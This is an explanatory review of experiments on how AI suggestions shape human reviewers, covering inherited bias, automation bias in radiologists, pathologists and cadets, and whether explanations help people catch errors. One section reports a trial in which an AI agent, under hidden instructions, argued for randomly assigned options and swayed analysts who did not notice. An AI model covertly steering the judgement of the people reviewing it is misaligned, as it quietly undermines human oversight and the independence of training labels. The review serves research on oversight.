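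Even in the longer version, participants took on only about a fifth of the algorithm's bias, compared with about two-fifths in the faces experiment when averaged the same way. This may be because people already tended to see sadness when they started judging faces, but had no tendency to see dots moving right. That is only a guess, because the two tasks differ in many other ways.

Afterwards, participants said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one. Glickman and Sharot calculated that both had influenced them equally, but they had to measure a change in bias and a change in error on the same scale, and these are hard to compare. The evidence that people underestimate a biased model's influence is therefore weaker than the evidence for the drift itself.

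The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers prompted it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the pictures showed white men. In the United States, about 44% of financial managers are men of any race. Fifty participants repeatedly chose which of six people of different races and genders was most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed 100 sets of three generated pictures, for 1.5 seconds each, and chose again. They picked white men 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that viewed abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

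Abstract patterns are not the ideal comparison, because real photographs of mostly white managers might have had the same effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence that skewed pictures influence people than that AI-generated ones are especially influential. It also tested only the model's effect on people, since Stable Diffusion learned nothing from the participants.

### After the model is switched off

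Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the drift lasts. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) removed the AI to see what influence remained. Their participants played clinicians looking for an invented disease in tissue samples, which were squares of dark and light cells. They had an explicit, easy rule for classifying each sample as positive or negative by its majority colour. A simulated AI's classification appeared above each sample. It was always wrong for samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and right for all others.

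In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who had the AI misjudged about two of the ten samples it got wrong, while those without it misjudged fewer than one. The first group could see the AI's verdict as they decided, so they could have simply copied it. In the second, 199 people recruited online judged 60 samples with or without the AI, and then all of them judged 25 more without it. In the third, 197 people judged 40 samples with the AI and 40 without, and half of them started with the AI.

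The same researchers repeated the test with 243 people in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). The table shows how often participants made the same error as the AI. For 2026, it includes only AI users who had not read a warning about AI mistakes.

| Experiment | With the AI | After the AI was switched off | People who had not used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5% |
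| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, third experiment | 35% | 24% | 6% |

In the 2023 experiments, participants made almost no errors on the other samples, so they had learned one specific mistake rather than become careless in general. They also extended that mistake to new cases. When Vicente and Matute showed them samples split exactly 50/50, which have no right answer, former AI users in the second experiment chose the category favoured by the AI's error 2.9 times out of five, compared with 2.2 for people who had never used the AI. In the third experiment, the figures were 3.7 and 2.7.

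The researchers considered whether people needed time to take back control of the task. The 50/50 samples suggest learning instead, as does the third experiment, where errors barely fell after the AI was gone. Participants also received no feedback during the task, so some may have reasonably concluded that the AI's verdicts reflected something missing from the instructions. The reason hardly matters for a feedback loop, because the wrong labels would enter the training data either way.

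Practicing without the AI first did not protect people from its errors. People who began without it got only 7% of the critical samples wrong, but once it was switched on they got 37% wrong, the same as people who had used it from the start. Noticing that the AI made mistakes was not enough to prevent these errors either. In the second experiment, 58% of the AI's users noticed mistakes, and in the third, 81% of participants did. In the 2026 replication, the unwarned users who noticed mistakes estimated the AI's error rate at 19%, close to the true 17%. Like the students who used Skitka's automated aid, they knew roughly how often the AI failed and still repeated many of its errors.

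Participants also varied widely. In the second experiment, the mean was 35% with a standard deviation of 39 points, which suggests that some participants followed the AI almost every time and others hardly ever. Those who made the most errors also tended to rate the AI as more accurate and more helpful in the first two experiments, but not in the third. A company that asks its reviewers to rate a model might therefore get the most favorable ratings from the people the model misled most.

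Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, also found that the AI's errors persisted, in a study framed as medical training. The effect has therefore been replicated, but by overlapping teams using much the same task. The experiments were also brief. The 2023 paper describes an influence on behaviour "in the long term", but the phase without AI came immediately after the phase with it, and the 2026 replication took about 13 minutes in total.

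### Passing a machine's habits from person to person

A habit learned from a model might die out as people learn from one another. Researchers test this with transmission chains, in which each participant sees an earlier participant's solution before attempting a problem. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) used 177 people to build 1,600 chains of eight players. Players looked for a high-scoring eight-step route through a small network in which some steps lost them 100 points. People tend to avoid routes with a large loss, even when later gains would outweigh it. In half the chains, the second player was an algorithm with the opposite tendency.

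On problems where human caution lowered scores, the player right after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than would otherwise be expected. The next player scored about 13 points more, which could be chance, and later players had no advantage. People copied high-scoring routes more often, but when scores were equal they copied fewer of the algorithm's moves, although nobody had told them which routes were the algorithm's. They seem to have dropped the moves that went against their inclinations.

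Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, found a more lasting effect with a similar puzzle. They divided 1,155 people into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. The best strategy was to accept early losses in order to reach much larger rewards. Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered it. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people were still using it in the last generation. In each later generation of the mixed populations, between 30% and 50% of people could describe it in words.

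The most likely reason for the difference is that people in the later study could choose whom to learn from. They saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, and 87% of them picked the highest scorer. On each of four networks, they also replayed the moves of the player they chose before trying the puzzle themselves, which gave them more chance to grasp the principle.

The algorithm in both studies offered something useful and did not learn from the people, so applying the results to a model's errors takes some guesswork. Reviewers rarely see a score that would expose a bad habit, and they may do little to resist an error that fits their existing inclinations, as the lean towards "more sad" did. An error that clashes with their intuitions should fade sooner once the model is gone, but most workplaces keep the model. When Brinkmann and colleagues simulated chains with algorithms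 placed throughout instead of only near the start, the algorithms' influence lasted.

Mixed chains have done well in creative work. The review *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reports that people and models taking turns produce better results than human-only or AI-only groups, and more varied results than AI-only groups. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites similar results for networks that revise stories, along with early signs that opinions end up less polarised in mixed networks. People can evidently counteract a model's tendency towards sameness. But stories have no correct answer, so these results don't show whether people would also remove a model's factual errors. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) varies whether a person or an AI agent plans, writes, reviews or revises each story, which could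 help isolate the effect of reviewing.

### Conversations with language models

Experiments with language models give mixed evidence on whether people's standards shift. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people used one of three commercial models as a thinking partner and then rated their own values. Compared with a control group's, their ratings had shifted towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points. The difference had almost vanished by the next phase of the experiment. People's opinions of the model did not predict whose ratings had shifted, which is another reason not to rely on reviewers' own accounts of its influence.

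This is the clearest evidence against a lasting drift, though values that people have held for years are probably harder to change than a rule about tissue samples they learned minutes earlier. A new moderator's idea of abuse may be more like the tissue rule, while an experienced moderator's may be more like a long-held value.

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) studied how people and a language model influenced each other during debates. Participants' self-reported opinions hardly changed. When the model had information about the person it was debating, both sides' positions shifted more during the conversation. However, the model was not retrained, so its shift in response to one conversation did not carry over to the next user.

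Studies of writing assistants also disagree. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), which tests whether a deliberately biased assistant passes gender bias into students' essays, cites work in which biased autocomplete changed users' attitudes, often without their noticing, and a German-language study that found no gender bias in students' writing. The German-language study is weak evidence that assistants don't pass on bias, because it found no significant bias in the assistant's suggestions either.

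A resemblance between people's errors and a model's does not show that one caused the other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the biases of human forecasters with those of language models and found a correlation of 0.87 for the period before ChatGPT was released. The forecasters could not have learned these biases from ChatGPT, and the models had probably absorbed them from human writing. The baseline trials in the faces experiment and the unassisted groups in the tissue experiments are therefore valuable, because they show the errors people make without the model's influence.

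### One turn of the loop

No one in these experiments retrained a model on the answers of people it had influenced. Glickman and Sharot came closest, but they stopped after their new participants had drifted. A second network trained on those participants' answers would have started from more biased labels than the first, and it might have amplified the bias again. It might also have added less bias than the first if participants' answers had become more consistent as they drifted, since the first network amplified bias much less in clean labels than in noisy ones. Training a second network to find out would have taken fairly little extra work.

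The participants were mostly lay people doing tasks they had never done before, and they had little reason to care about being right. Those in the faces and dots experiments earned £7.50 to £9 an hour, plus a bonus of 50p to £2 for good performance. Expert reviewers with something at stake may hold on to their standards better. But they may also see a model's suggestions for months, while participants in the faces experiment saw 300. There is little evidence on experts, but Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians repeatedly saw a model's predictions about a kidney condition in children. The clinicians' own decisions changed, apparently unintentionally.

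## Experiments on reviewers who are shown wrong suggestions

In the tissue-sample experiments, lay participants repeated the AI's error about 35% of the time while its verdict was on screen. Other researchers have run comparable tests on radiologists, pathologists, military cadets and statistical analysts, and found rates from about 4% to more than 80%. Part of that variation comes from differences in the people and the tasks, but a good deal of it comes from differences in what the researchers counted. All of these experiments cover only the part of the loop from a model's suggestion to a reviewer's answer, and in none of them did researchers retrain a model on the answers.

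### Three rates for the same mistakes

The simplest measure of automation bias is the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers accept. A stricter measure counts only cases in which a reviewer first had the right answer and gave it up after seeing wrong advice, which medical researchers call negative consultations.

Suppose a moderator reviews 500 posts and the model is wrong about 100 of them. Judging alone, she would have been wrong about 20 of those 100. When she sees the model's suggestions, she accepts its mistakes on those 20 and on 10 others that she would have judged correctly.

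| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Correct first judgements overturned by wrong advice | 10 of 80 | 12.5% |
| Overturned judgements as a share of everything reviewed | 10 of 500 | 2% |

The 30% matters most to a company that retrains on her decisions, because it determines how many of the model's mistakes return as training labels. The 12.5% better measures the harm the suggestions did, since she would have made the other 20 mistakes anyway. If a model tends to fail on posts that people also find hard, the first rate goes up even when the model influences no one. The 2% depends heavily on how often the model is wrong, so it can be low just because the model makes few mistakes.

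The stricter measure requires a record of the first judgement, which is hard to get without affecting the second. A reviewer who has just typed her own answer may feel committed to it and switch less often than she would at work. Collecting the first judgements weeks earlier avoids this, but people often answer a hard question differently the second time, and some of those changes will look like automation bias.

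When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a reviewer moves toward the model's suggestion. If a pathologist's first estimate is 20%, the model's is 40% and she settles on 30%, she has moved halfway, so the "weight of advice" is 0.5. A high weight is not necessarily a sign of bias, because averaging the two estimates is sensible if she and the model are about equally accurate and make independent mistakes.

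### Radiologists and pathologists

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

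These effects are among the largest in the literature, but they come from comparing right suggestions with wrong ones, not readers with AI and readers without it. If the least experienced group would have rated 60% correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies, which do not establish how large or lasting the effects are. Still, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. If a hospital trained its next model on those ratings, most of them would be wrong in the cases where the earlier model had made a mistake.

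The most detailed test of experts to use the stricter count found a much smaller number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. More than half of the experts had over 15 years' experience. Two weeks later they saw the same images again, this time with estimates from a real AI model, which had been trained on one of the three collections the images came from. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

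The researchers scored an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for a common kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, the model was wrong and an expert who had been correct ended up wrong too. Earlier medical studies had reported rates between 6% and 11%.

The 7% is a share of all 560 cases, including those in which the model was right or the expert had started out wrong. The rate among correct judgements exposed to wrong advice must therefore be higher. However, no expert estimated the same image twice without the model, so some of the 38 cases may have involved experts whose estimates hovered around 25% and would have crossed that threshold anyway.

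Good advice also led experts to correct 29 earlier mistakes. Switching to the model's side of the 25% threshold therefore did slightly more harm than good. But the experts' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Practice could explain some of that gain, since everyone worked without the model first. If the gain is real, the labels from this review would be better on average but would also contain new errors caused by the model.

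The experts gave the model's estimate a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier estimate 0.55. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as moderate anchoring, but it is also close to how a sensible person would weigh a second opinion of similar quality. The better evidence of bias is that the experts still moved towards the model's estimates when those estimates were poor, though less strongly.

For half the images, the experts had only ten seconds. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement 19 times with the time limit and 19 times without it. The average error in those cases rose from 19 points to 28 under the limit, though with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that the limit increased reliance on the model, which rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the model) to 1 (adopting its estimate).

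Experts were also more confident with the model's help, and the more confident they were, the more closely they had followed it. A company that rechecks only the labels its reviewers feel unsure about could therefore miss many errors that came from the model.

### Physicians who had taken a course on AI

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial published in NEJM AI in 2026. The participants were 44 physicians registered in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. One group got error-free suggestions, while the other got suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors, in three of the six cases according to the newsletter AI-Rx.

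NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that physicians exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% never saw its suggestions, physicians in the group exposed to errors saw a wrong suggestion in at most about 35% of their cases, so the difference between the groups understates the effect of reading a wrong suggestion.

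AI-Rx concludes that the answer is better system design, not better education, but the trial can't support the claim about education. Everyone in it had taken the 20-hour course, so it shows that the training did not make physicians immune to wrong suggestions, but not whether it helped. In Skitka's flight experiments, teaching students about this kind of error reduced how often they followed wrong instructions.

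### Decisions with two defensible answers

Many of reviewers' decisions have no answer key, such as whether a post is satire or harassment, or which of two good summaries is better. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, released *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, a randomised trial of how an AI agent influences experts on such questions. The paper describes the usual assumption that the agent does the legwork while the expert makes the decisions that matter.

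In the trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), 50 analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a dataset from a fictional farming cooperative. All had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics for working out what caused what. They had to estimate how much an advisory service had raised farms' productivity and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. During the work they had to make four analytical decisions, which *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists along with the final recommendation.

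| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between them | Compare how much each group changed over time |
| Which farms the result should cover | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By how much they produce |
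| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

Neither option is a mistake. Yield per hectare shows whether farms grew more, and yield per unit of cost shows whether they grew more for the money they spent. Weighting farms equally describes the typical member, while weighting by production describes the cooperative's total output. The data can't show which of these a board should care about.

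For each decision and each analyst, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The decisions had no correct answer, so the researchers could not calculate an error rate and instead measured the agent's influence directly. If the agent had no effect, analysts would choose the option it was assigned to favour about half the time.

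The analysts agreed with the agent 86% of the time across the four analytical decisions, so they were about 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it than if the agent favoured the alternative. When an analyst already favoured one option and the agent favoured the other, the analyst switched 60% of the time. That 60% is the closest equivalent to the stricter count in medicine, although the judgement the analyst gave up was not a "correct" one.

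The agent usually got its way without an outright reversal, however. On 77% of decisions, it had stated its preference before the analyst took any position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Much of what the trial measured may therefore be people accepting a reasonable default on a question they had not thought about.

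The agent's preference made a difference of 17 points to the final recommendation, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Each analyst made only one recommendation, so the trial had less power to detect an effect here. The agent could also affect the recommendation indirectly, because the earlier choices helped determine whether the estimated benefit cleared the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four analytical decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Exploratory results from 50 people tend to look better than they would in a new sample, but it is plausible that an agent can affect a conclusion by influencing the steps that lead to it, even if its advice on the conclusion itself has little effect.

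When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent. About half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that six analysts guessed the trial was about AI's influence, but nobody suspected that the agent's preferences had been assigned at random.

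Reviewers who leave the agent out of their justifications aren't necessarily deceiving themselves. The researchers had asked them to justify their choice, and a sound argument does that wherever it came from. But some developers collect reviewers' written reasons as well as their labels, and would mistake the model's arguments for independent confirmation if reviewers repeated them as their own.

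The agent was instructed to take a side and seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. A more balanced agent would probably have had less influence. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, nearly a third had at most two years' analysis experience, and the study used only one task, with synthetic data. Herdağdelen and colleagues also registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had begun. None of these limitations seem likely to explain a 72-point gap, but they make the figure a poor predictor of how much an agent that presents both sides would influence an agronomist, for example.

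The agent also improved the work in ways that are easier to check. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A manager who compared the two sets of analyses for errors would rightly prefer the assisted ones, but wouldn't detect the agent's preferences, because they influenced defensible choices rather than causing errors.

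### Many reviewers, one model

In the trial, separate coin flips assigned the preferences of each analyst's agent, so the preferences cancelled out across the group. They would not cancel out in ordinary use, because the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when the researchers ran it without assigned preferences.

Suppose that reviewers without a model would split evenly on some question, so that any two of them agree half the time. If they all see the same model's suggestion and each independently follows it 86% of the time, two reviewers will agree 76% of the time, and a majority vote among five will match the suggestion 98% of the time. Companies often have several people label the same case so that individual quirks cancel out. Here the vote would remove the few dissenting judgements and record the model's suggestion. Retraining a model on those answers would do little to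 steer it away from that suggestion.

Herdağdelen and colleagues give a general warning about this, which Wright quotes: "Apparent consensus may then reflect the model’s priors rather than independent judgment". An arbitrary preference could become a convention that nobody chose. Whether that does harm depends on the question. A cooperative that always measures yield per hectare at least gets consistent reports. But if moderators everywhere adopt one model's arbitrary line between satire and harassment, the people on the wrong side of it are harmed.

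### Reviewers who reject good advice

The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people trust their own judgement over an algorithm's advice even when they have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement.

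An experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, is some of the best evidence that automation bias can be low. The cadets had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds to look before giving a first answer. They then received advice, which they were told came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age from nine countries, who had all attended university and done the same task in an earlier survey.

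In the easier rounds, where the features were visible enough to check, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was correct, and the public did so in 9.0%. Among trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age and attitudes to AI. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but the description made almost no difference to how often the public switched.

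The cadets and the public differed in more than West Point's training, which the researchers cautiously credit for the gap. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52% for the public. With two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but it may still reflect the kind of people who go to West Point more than their training there.

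Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure is probably too high. The cadets' 516 trials roughly equal the number of easier trials in which they would have received any AI advice (236 cadets × five trials each × 44% with AI advice, or about 519). The count therefore appears to include trials in which the cadet kept her first answer because the advice already matched it.

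Medical studies give firmer evidence that people waste good advice. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool outperformed two-thirds of the participating radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their performance on average. They often overrode its confident predictions. Sánchez cites a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance, although the model alone scored 92%. Some physicians with access may have asked it the wrong questions instead of rejecting its answers.

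Rejecting good suggestions damages training data too. In the example of 500 posts, the model was right about 400. If the moderator wrongly overturned 5% of those, she would add 20 wrong labels to the 30 she let through. But those 20 may do less harm in retraining than the other 30 if they are scattered across many kinds of post.

Mistaken corrections can also be biased in one direction. In *Humans Monitoring AI*, Parker (2026) describes an experiment on this by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, published in *PNAS Nexus*. Education experts reviewed the same recommended grades for students' work, but the researchers told some that the grades came from an AI algorithm and others that they came from a human grader. When a recommended grade was harsher than the expert would have given, experts raised it more if they thought it came from an AI. Parker reports that the resulting gap in fairness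 was 22% larger under the AI label, but doesn't give its absolute size.

This is nearly the reverse of the faces experiment, where people switched to their partner's answer at least about twice as often when they believed the partner was an AI. People's roles may explain the difference. Experienced graders have their own standards and the authority to overrule a recommendation, and they may feel freer to overrule a machine than a colleague. People judging faces at a glance have little basis for rejecting the machine's answer. A model retrained on corrections from graders who believed they were reviewing an AI would learn to be more lenient than one retrained on corrections from graders who believed they were reviewing a colleague. That might be an improvement if the original grades were too harsh, but the added leniency would come from the label on the recommendation, not from the students'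 work.

### Why the rates differ so much

Some of the variation comes from differences in how the rates were calculated. The pathologists' 7% and the cadets' 3.9% both include cases in which the advice was right, while Dratsch and colleagues' results for wrong suggestions do not. But even among wrong suggestions, the rates range from 8% of cadets' trials to most of the radiologists' ratings, and the differences in calculation can't explain a range that wide.

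How often reviewers follow wrong suggestions probably depends most on how hard the suggestions are to check. A cadet could compare three visible features with a guide, a radiologist has no such key to a mammogram, and the analysts in Anthropic's trial had nothing to check the agent's preference against. The rates of following wrong suggestions rise in that order, but difficulty doesn't explain every result. Skitka's students and the people who classified tissue samples often followed wrong advice that they could easily have checked, so reviewers also have to think checking is worth doing.

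Experience helped in some experiments but not in others. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners, and among the pathology experts, reliance on the model fell by about 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale of years in the field. But in Anthropic's trial, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to 凤凰网. The neuroscience magazine The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. A mediocre tool can only help a weak reader but may well make a strong one worse, because the best readers have the most correct judgements to lose. The magazine also cites an experiment in which manipulated listing prices swayed estate agents as much as students, though the students admitted the influence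 and most of the agents credited their professional judgement.

A likely explanation is that experience protects people from wrong suggestions only when it lets them answer the question independently. The analysts were experienced in statistics, but that would have helped them little in deciding whether a farming cooperative should care more about yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost.

The evidence on workload is thin. A ten-second limit made the pathology experts rely on the model more but didn't make them abandon more correct judgements, and Rosbach and colleagues cite other experiments in which time pressure reduced reliance on automation. They also point out that pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown. An experiment with 20 images can't reproduce the effect of reviewing hundreds in a day.

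Timing could explain part of the gap between the cadets and the radiologists, because the cadets had to answer before they saw any advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians, like lay people, deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement. The explanations that come with a suggestion can also change how often people follow it.

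The last difference is how often the advice is wrong. The experimenters made it wrong for 30% of the main set of mammograms, half of the physicians' cases and about half of the cadets' trials. Few companies would use a model that is wrong this often. Frequent errors can make participants suspicious, so reviewers at work may accept a larger share of the errors they see. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

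Reviewers who accept a larger share of a model's mistakes can still leave fewer wrong labels if the model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose one company's model is wrong on 300 of every 1,000 posts and its wary reviewers accept 40% of the mistakes, which leaves 120 wrong labels. A second company's model is wrong on only 50, and its trusting reviewers accept 70% of the mistakes, which leaves 35. The second company's reviewers corrected only 15 posts, however, compared with 180 at the first company. If users took up new slang that the second model misreads, its reviewers' habit of accepting suggestions would let many of the new mistakes through.

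## Experiments on whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

Many systems show reviewers a reason with each suggestion, in the hope that bad reasoning will reveal mistakes. If a moderation model calls a post abusive and highlights the word "Tuesday", the moderator can see that something has gone wrong. But a reason could also make any answer more convincing. If the model highlights a reclaimed insult instead, its mistaken flag looks better justified than it would without a reason.

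The experiments on this question measure how reviewers answer when they are given a suggestion with an explanation. Researchers did not retrain a model on those answers in any of the experiments, although one team also measured what people believed after the explanations were gone.

One argument for explanations is that people may ignore good advice if they can't see the reason for it. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. On recorded calls, it had recognised more arrests than dispatchers, and faster. Yet in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than those who didn't. The alerts came without reasons, so dispatchers had no way to tell a good one from a false one.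 Hildt thinks this may be why they disregarded the alerts, but also mentions poor training and the number of false alerts. No one has studied which of these mattered.

### What reviewers see

Most explanations take one of four forms.

| Explanation | What the reviewer sees | What it doesn't tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Colour over the parts of an image that most affected the output | What the model made of those parts |
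| Feature list | Words or measurements, each with a score for how far it raised or lowered the prediction | Whether those features ought to matter |
| Similar examples | Past or typical cases that resemble this one | Whether the resemblance is relevant |
| Written rationale | A few sentences arguing for the answer | Whether the model reached its answer that way |

Some models, such as short decision trees, are simple enough for a person to read directly. For a neural network, developers usually add a second method that approximates its behaviour. One popular method, LIME, makes small changes to a case, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Another, SHAP, divides the credit for the prediction among the features. If a model predicts the price of a flat, either method might produce a line such as "balcony: +€500".

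Explanations from tools such as LIME are approximations and can be wrong about the network. Hildt cites a study that trained three networks to recognise stages of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. All three were more than 82% accurate, but LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each. The networks may have used different evidence, or LIME may have described some of them inaccurately. A doctor looking at one highlighted scan could not tell which. Most experiments measure how people respond to an explanation, not whether it describes the network accurately.

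### More convincing, right or wrong

By 2020 many studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. But in almost all of them, as Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the AI was much more accurate than the people, and it would have done better alone than they did with its help. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with explained advice, while the AI alone reached 87%. When the AI is that far ahead, an explanation can raise people's accuracy just by making them agree with the AI more often.

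Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 people recruited online, using an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. Participants judged whether beer reviews were positive in one task and whether book reviews were positive in another. In the third, they answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI judged 84% of the reviews correctly and answered 65% of the logic questions correctly. Everyone who worked with it saw its suggestion and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words in a review or a short written argument for an answer to a logic question.

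On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's suggestion and confidence score, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its suggestion. No kind of explanation significantly improved overall accuracy over the confidence score alone on any of the three tasks. Explaining the suggested answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions it lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, because people became more likely to accept the suggestion in both cases.

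On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise those mistakes without help, and participants learned after every review whether they had been right, which reviewers at work seldom do. One participant reported no longer taking the AI's advice after two wrong answers. The results for wrong suggestions also rest on only eight reviews in each set and seven logic questions.

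Explanations may have added little because participants could already see the AI's confidence score. In both sets of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 suggestions it was less confident about, so a participant who checked those more carefully would have looked closely at nearly every mistake. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. Participants then agreed with those suggestions less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Some of the added disagreement was probably with correct suggestions, since 18 of the 25 were right.

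On the beer reviews, participants who saw explanations written by a person were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence, but more of them found the AI's help useful (70% compared with 57%). A company that chose between the two designs by asking its reviewers which they preferred would probably pick the explanations.

### Heat maps over scans

A good explanation ought to help reviewers notice when a model is systematically biased. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with clinicians in a 2023 JAMA study. Suggestions from a systematically biased model cut the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and adding heat maps as explanations did not restore it.

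Heat maps have also added little to the predictions of better models. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. The last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. This was one of only eight studies (15.7%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

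In another experiment, heat maps seem to have lowered reviewers' accuracy. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 94 student and qualified radiographers to look for fractures and other problems in X-rays of arms and hands. Participants judged each image alone, then with a heat map, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. When the patient did have a problem, accuracy fell from 66% to 58% after the heat map and rose to 72% after the diagnosis. A table in the paper gives a smaller fall, from 62.7% to 58.5%.

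The radiographers saw the heat map before the AI's diagnosis, so they knew which areas had influenced the model but not what it had concluded. A map centred on healthy bone might have drawn their attention away from a fracture elsewhere, which is a reason for caution about showing heat maps on their own. The experiment is at best a rough guide to how heat maps work in a hospital, because the AI was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations, 43% of participants used a phone, and the participants' unaided accuracy was barely better than guessing.

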